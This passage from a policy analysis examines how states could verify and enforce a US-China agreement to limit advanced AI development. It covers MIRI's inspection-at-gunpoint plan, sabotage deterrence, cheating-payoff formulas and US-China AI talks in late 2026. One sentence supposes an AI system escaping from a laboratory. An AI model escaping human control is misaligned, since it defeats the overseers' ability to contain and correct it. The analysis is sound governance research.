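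The argument is strong against a treaty on how states may use AI, but much weaker against a ban on large training runs, which need chips and electricity that inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on knowing where the chips are. They want export controls to cover hardware, cloud services and chips already abroad, and they admit that current controls have gaps. They mention fraud charges in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought to use restricted chips through the cloud. If inspectors could not track chips in a country that had agreed to inspections, export officials would have even more trouble tracking them in a country that had not.

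Denial might still work for a while. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". He also said Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy because they were trying to develop their own. If they succeed, the United States will lose control over China's chip supply.

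Their history is selective too. They write that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating", which is hard to reconcile with the CIA's secret germ bomblet. Their example of Germany after 1919 is better, although its lesson is about weak enforcement.

### Inspection backed by force, and sabotage

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would include China in an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. OpenAI, for example, would sell products based on its existing models instead of creating smarter ones, and American and Chinese auditors would work inside the company to check that it complied. The researcher who describes the plan points out that American nuclear power plants already have two resident government inspectors each.

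If a state could not prove that it was complying, the others would demand more intrusive inspections, then impose sanctions, and might finally destroy its AI data centres. The researcher calls this "verification at gunpoint". The coalition would make the same threats against countries outside the agreement, so refusing to join would not let China build AI without facing them.

MIRI's plan assumes that leaders believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A leader who believed this would have no reason to build it in secret. The threat of bombing therefore has to deter a government that doesn't share the belief, or that thinks its own scientists can control what they build. Its rivals would also have to find a secret data centre before they could bomb it, and bombing a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

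If the coalition stopped its own research, it might also no longer know what a secret effort could achieve. Some people have suggested that international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as a cheat might have. The MIRI researcher is undecided about this idea, because the shadow project could create the danger it was supposed to measure.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on a threat that needs no agreement. They expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, with anything from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres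 far from cities and give rivals some view of what happens inside those centres.

Sabotage is a greater threat to the joint project than to a secret one, because everyone would know where the joint project's data centres were, while a cheat could spread its chips among small sites. By the logic of Hendrycks and colleagues, an excluded China would also have a reason to attack the joint project, since it could see the project as a bid by the United States and its allies to dominate everyone else. The members could reduce that fear by letting Chinese observers see what the project was training, even if China had no vote and no access to the model weights.

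### When would cheating stop paying?

Each of these plans tries to make cheating a bad bet. The inequality used earlier for Open Skies also applies here. Let *d* be the chance that other states detect a secret effort in time to stop it, *G* the value of the prize if they don't, and *L* the penalty if they do. Cheating fails to pay if

*d* / (1 − *d*) > *G* / *L*.

The invented example of combined detection methods gave detection chances of 59, 85 and 93 per cent over three years, all probably too high. At 59 per cent, a state would expect to lose by cheating only if the prize is worth less than about 1.4 times the penalty. That threshold rises to about 5.7 at 85 per cent and 13 at 93 per cent, so small improvements raise it a lot when detection is already good.

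The rule fails when the prize is decisive. A government that thinks the first superintelligence would give it lasting dominance might value success at 100 times any penalty that others could impose. It would then cheat unless the chance of detection exceeded 99 per cent, and nobody has proposed a system that could guarantee that.

However, the government would have to allow for failure. If its secret effort had only a 5 per cent chance of beating the joint project, the prize would be worth 5 times the penalty on average, which is just below the threshold at 85 per cent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating by keeping secret efforts small, even if they can't find all of them. Suspicion encourages cheating, because a government that believes its partners are cheating will also worry about falling behind.

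The rule also assumes that a cheat loses the whole prize when others detect it, which may not be true of AI. If a state has already trained a model and hidden copies, the others can close its data centre without getting the model back. Let *k* be the share of the prize that the cheat keeps after detection. Cheating now fails to pay only if

*d* / (1 − *d* + *kd*) > *G* / *L*.

The table gives the largest prize, as a multiple of the penalty, that each chance of detection can deter.

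| Chance of detection | Cheat keeps nothing | Cheat keeps half | Cheat keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 1.4 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 85% | 5.7 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| 93% | 13 | 1.7 | 0.93 |

If cheating is detected too late to take away what the cheat gained, even certain detection deters only when the penalty is larger than the gain. A secret effort with 100,000 chips could match Grok 4 in about five months, so an annual inspection might easily come too late. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) writes that a system that finds a forbidden run after the state has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants chips to report on their work during training and inspectors to be able to follow up quickly on suspicious signs.

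Even timely detection achieves little if nobody acts on it. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument about nuclear weapons in *After Detection—What?* (Foreign Affairs, 1961). He argued that detection deters a state from cheating only if it expects the response to leave it worse off, and he doubted that democracies would respond firmly. The evidence may be ambiguous, and leaders may not want to admit that their agreement has failed or to pay for rearmament.

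Iklé's point fits the same formula. Suppose other states detect 85 per cent of secret efforts but act on only half of those, and the cheat otherwise carries on as before. The effective chance of detection falls to 42.5 per cent, and the threshold drops from 5.7 to about 0.74. Such hesitation is realistic, since Washington took about six years to accuse Russia publicly of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Members of a joint AI project might hesitate longer, because an accusation could end a project in which they had invested heavily.

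The members could agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be, as Daley recommends. They could also make the first penalty automatic. If a state missed an inspection, for example, it would lose access to the project's models within days unless the others voted to restore it. A member that wanted to overlook the breach would then have to do so publicly.

### Terms that might make up for secrecy

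Membership changes both what a closed state could gain from a secret effort and what it would lose if caught. Suppose that the effort is worth 10 to the state and that sanctions would impose a loss of 1. With an 85 per cent chance of timely detection, cheating is worthwhile if the prize is more than 5.7 times the penalty, and here it is 10 times. Now suppose that membership gives the state benefits worth 1 that it would lose if caught. The total penalty is 2, the prize is only 5 times as large, and cheating is no longer worthwhile. But if the state also learned methods through membership that doubled the value of its secret effort, the ratio would return to 10. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that members should offer a closed state benefits that they can take back and that don't help it build its own model.

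Online access to the finished models largely meets this test. The project can immediately switch off access, along with voting rights, payments and trade privileges, but it can't withdraw weights that a state has copied or methods that researchers remember. Even with only online access, a developer can train its own model on another model's answers, as Dodge and Hochberg say DeepSeek almost certainly did with Western models. The project could limit the number of questions and watch for suspicious patterns, but a government could spread its questions over many accounts.

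The members could also require inspection before they provided any benefits. A closed state would declare its chips, open its data centres and let inspectors into its chip factories for a year or more before it could use the models. Intelligence agencies could compare the declaration with trade records and satellite images. A government with something to hide might withdraw at this stage, which would do the others little harm. But if it had moved 100,000 chips to an undeclared site before the inspectors arrived, it could pass every inspection at the declared sites.

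China and the other members would probably quarrel over whether inspections or benefits should come first, as negotiators quarreled over the order of steps in the disarmament talks with the Soviet Union. China could object that it would have to reveal its computing capacity to its main rival in return for benefits that might never come. The two sides could proceed in small steps, with China receiving a fixed benefit after each completed inspection. MacAskill's plan already calls for selling equity in stages to pay for successive training runs, so the members could tie each sale to an inspection.

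A third possible term is for a closed state to do sensitive computing on chips that it sends to a data centre in a neutral country both sides trust. Its researchers could use the chips remotely. Inspectors would not need the state's permission to enter, and it could not divert those chips to a secret effort at home. The other members could also turn them off. This would remove the danger only for the chips sent abroad, and the host country might seize them in a crisis.

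American policy is moving away from such an arrangement. According to AsiaOne, on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. This makes sense if the aim is to slow China down. But foreign governments can count the chips in those data centres and cut off Chinese users, and they can't do either with the Chinese-made chips that may replace them.

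A closed state would also worry that its partners might withdraw access over an unrelated dispute. China and the United States already use supplies as bargaining tools. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Beijing agreed in late November to keep allowing exports of several minerals used in semiconductors, but only until 27 January 2027. A day later Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China. A government in China's position would want several states to confirm a breach before anyone could cut it off. It might also keep some chips in reserve as insurance, which its partners would find hard to distinguish from preparations to cheat.

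Conditional participation on these terms looks safer than full membership, because it brings much the same inspections and gives away less. It is safer than exclusion only if the inspectors arrive before a state has hidden many chips and the members would act on a violation. Otherwise the members would restrain themselves in return for a promise they could not check or enforce.

### What the United States would have to accept

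China would be unlikely to open its data centres without seeing American ones. American openness would not be enough to reassure it, because reporters can find a large data centre in Texas but usually can't find out what it is computing. AI companies keep their training runs secret from foreigners and from one another. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would host half of the project's data centres, so it would have the best opportunity to cheat.

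Daley describes what equal terms might involve. The United States and China would each require advance notice of any training run above a certain size. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that were hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would check the records against lists of chips and could ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would set no limits, so each side would get only a warning of what the other was about to do.

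Even this could expose a lot, because one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Chinese monitors checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly the United States could mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks were and how a leading laboratory organised its work. They could also store the records and analyse them later with better AI.

Daley's main claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which raises doubts about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis can help inspectors catch cheating from fewer records, but it also lets them infer more secrets from the same records, so the inspected side may provide even fewer.

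He thinks governments can slow this cycle but not stop it. He proposes systems that separate the answer inspectors need from everything else and let the inspected side check what was recorded. So far researchers have tested ways to measure and reduce such leaks on six small tasks, which is far from a system that could withstand a hostile state. He also wants joint experiments to begin before negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing ideas for monitoring nuclear explosions that negotiators later used in the 1996 test ban treaty, but negotiators of an AI agreement would need results much sooner.

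The United States became more cautious about inspecting missiles and chemical weapons once its own proposals were about to apply to American sites. Chinese auditors at OpenAI would probably alarm American companies and members of Congress more than Russian inspectors at Pfizer did.

As the leader in AI, the United States may also have less reason to agree than China does. Daley notes that if a large enough lead could bring a lasting advantage, the leader would not want to warn its rivals. In that case, Washington's reluctance could prevent an agreement even if China were willing to open every data centre.

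The members could exclude China from the joint project and still have a warning agreement with it, under which each side gives the other notice of large training runs. They would know more about China's plans than if they excluded it without an agreement, and they would not have to share their models. But China would not have promised to pause when they did.

### Where US-China talks stood in early December 2026

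The two governments had begun to talk about AI risks, but they had not agreed to inspect anything. After a summit in Beijing in May, they held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Xi visited Washington later that month, and both sides said they would continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

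According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had scheduled the next round for 27 November. It named Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the first round.

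The incident channel would depend on each government reporting its own problems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A working channel could help if an AI system escaped from a laboratory and both governments wanted to contain it. It would not reveal a secret effort, because a government hiding one would not report it.

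Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

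Neither Trump nor Xi was publicly preparing for a joint project. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi had told a conference in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", but he was calling for open-source models and help for developing countries, neither of which would require China to accept inspectors.

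US-China relations were otherwise improving in some areas and tense in others. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that military officials had met twice in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and the two governments still disagreed about AI chips and export controls. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
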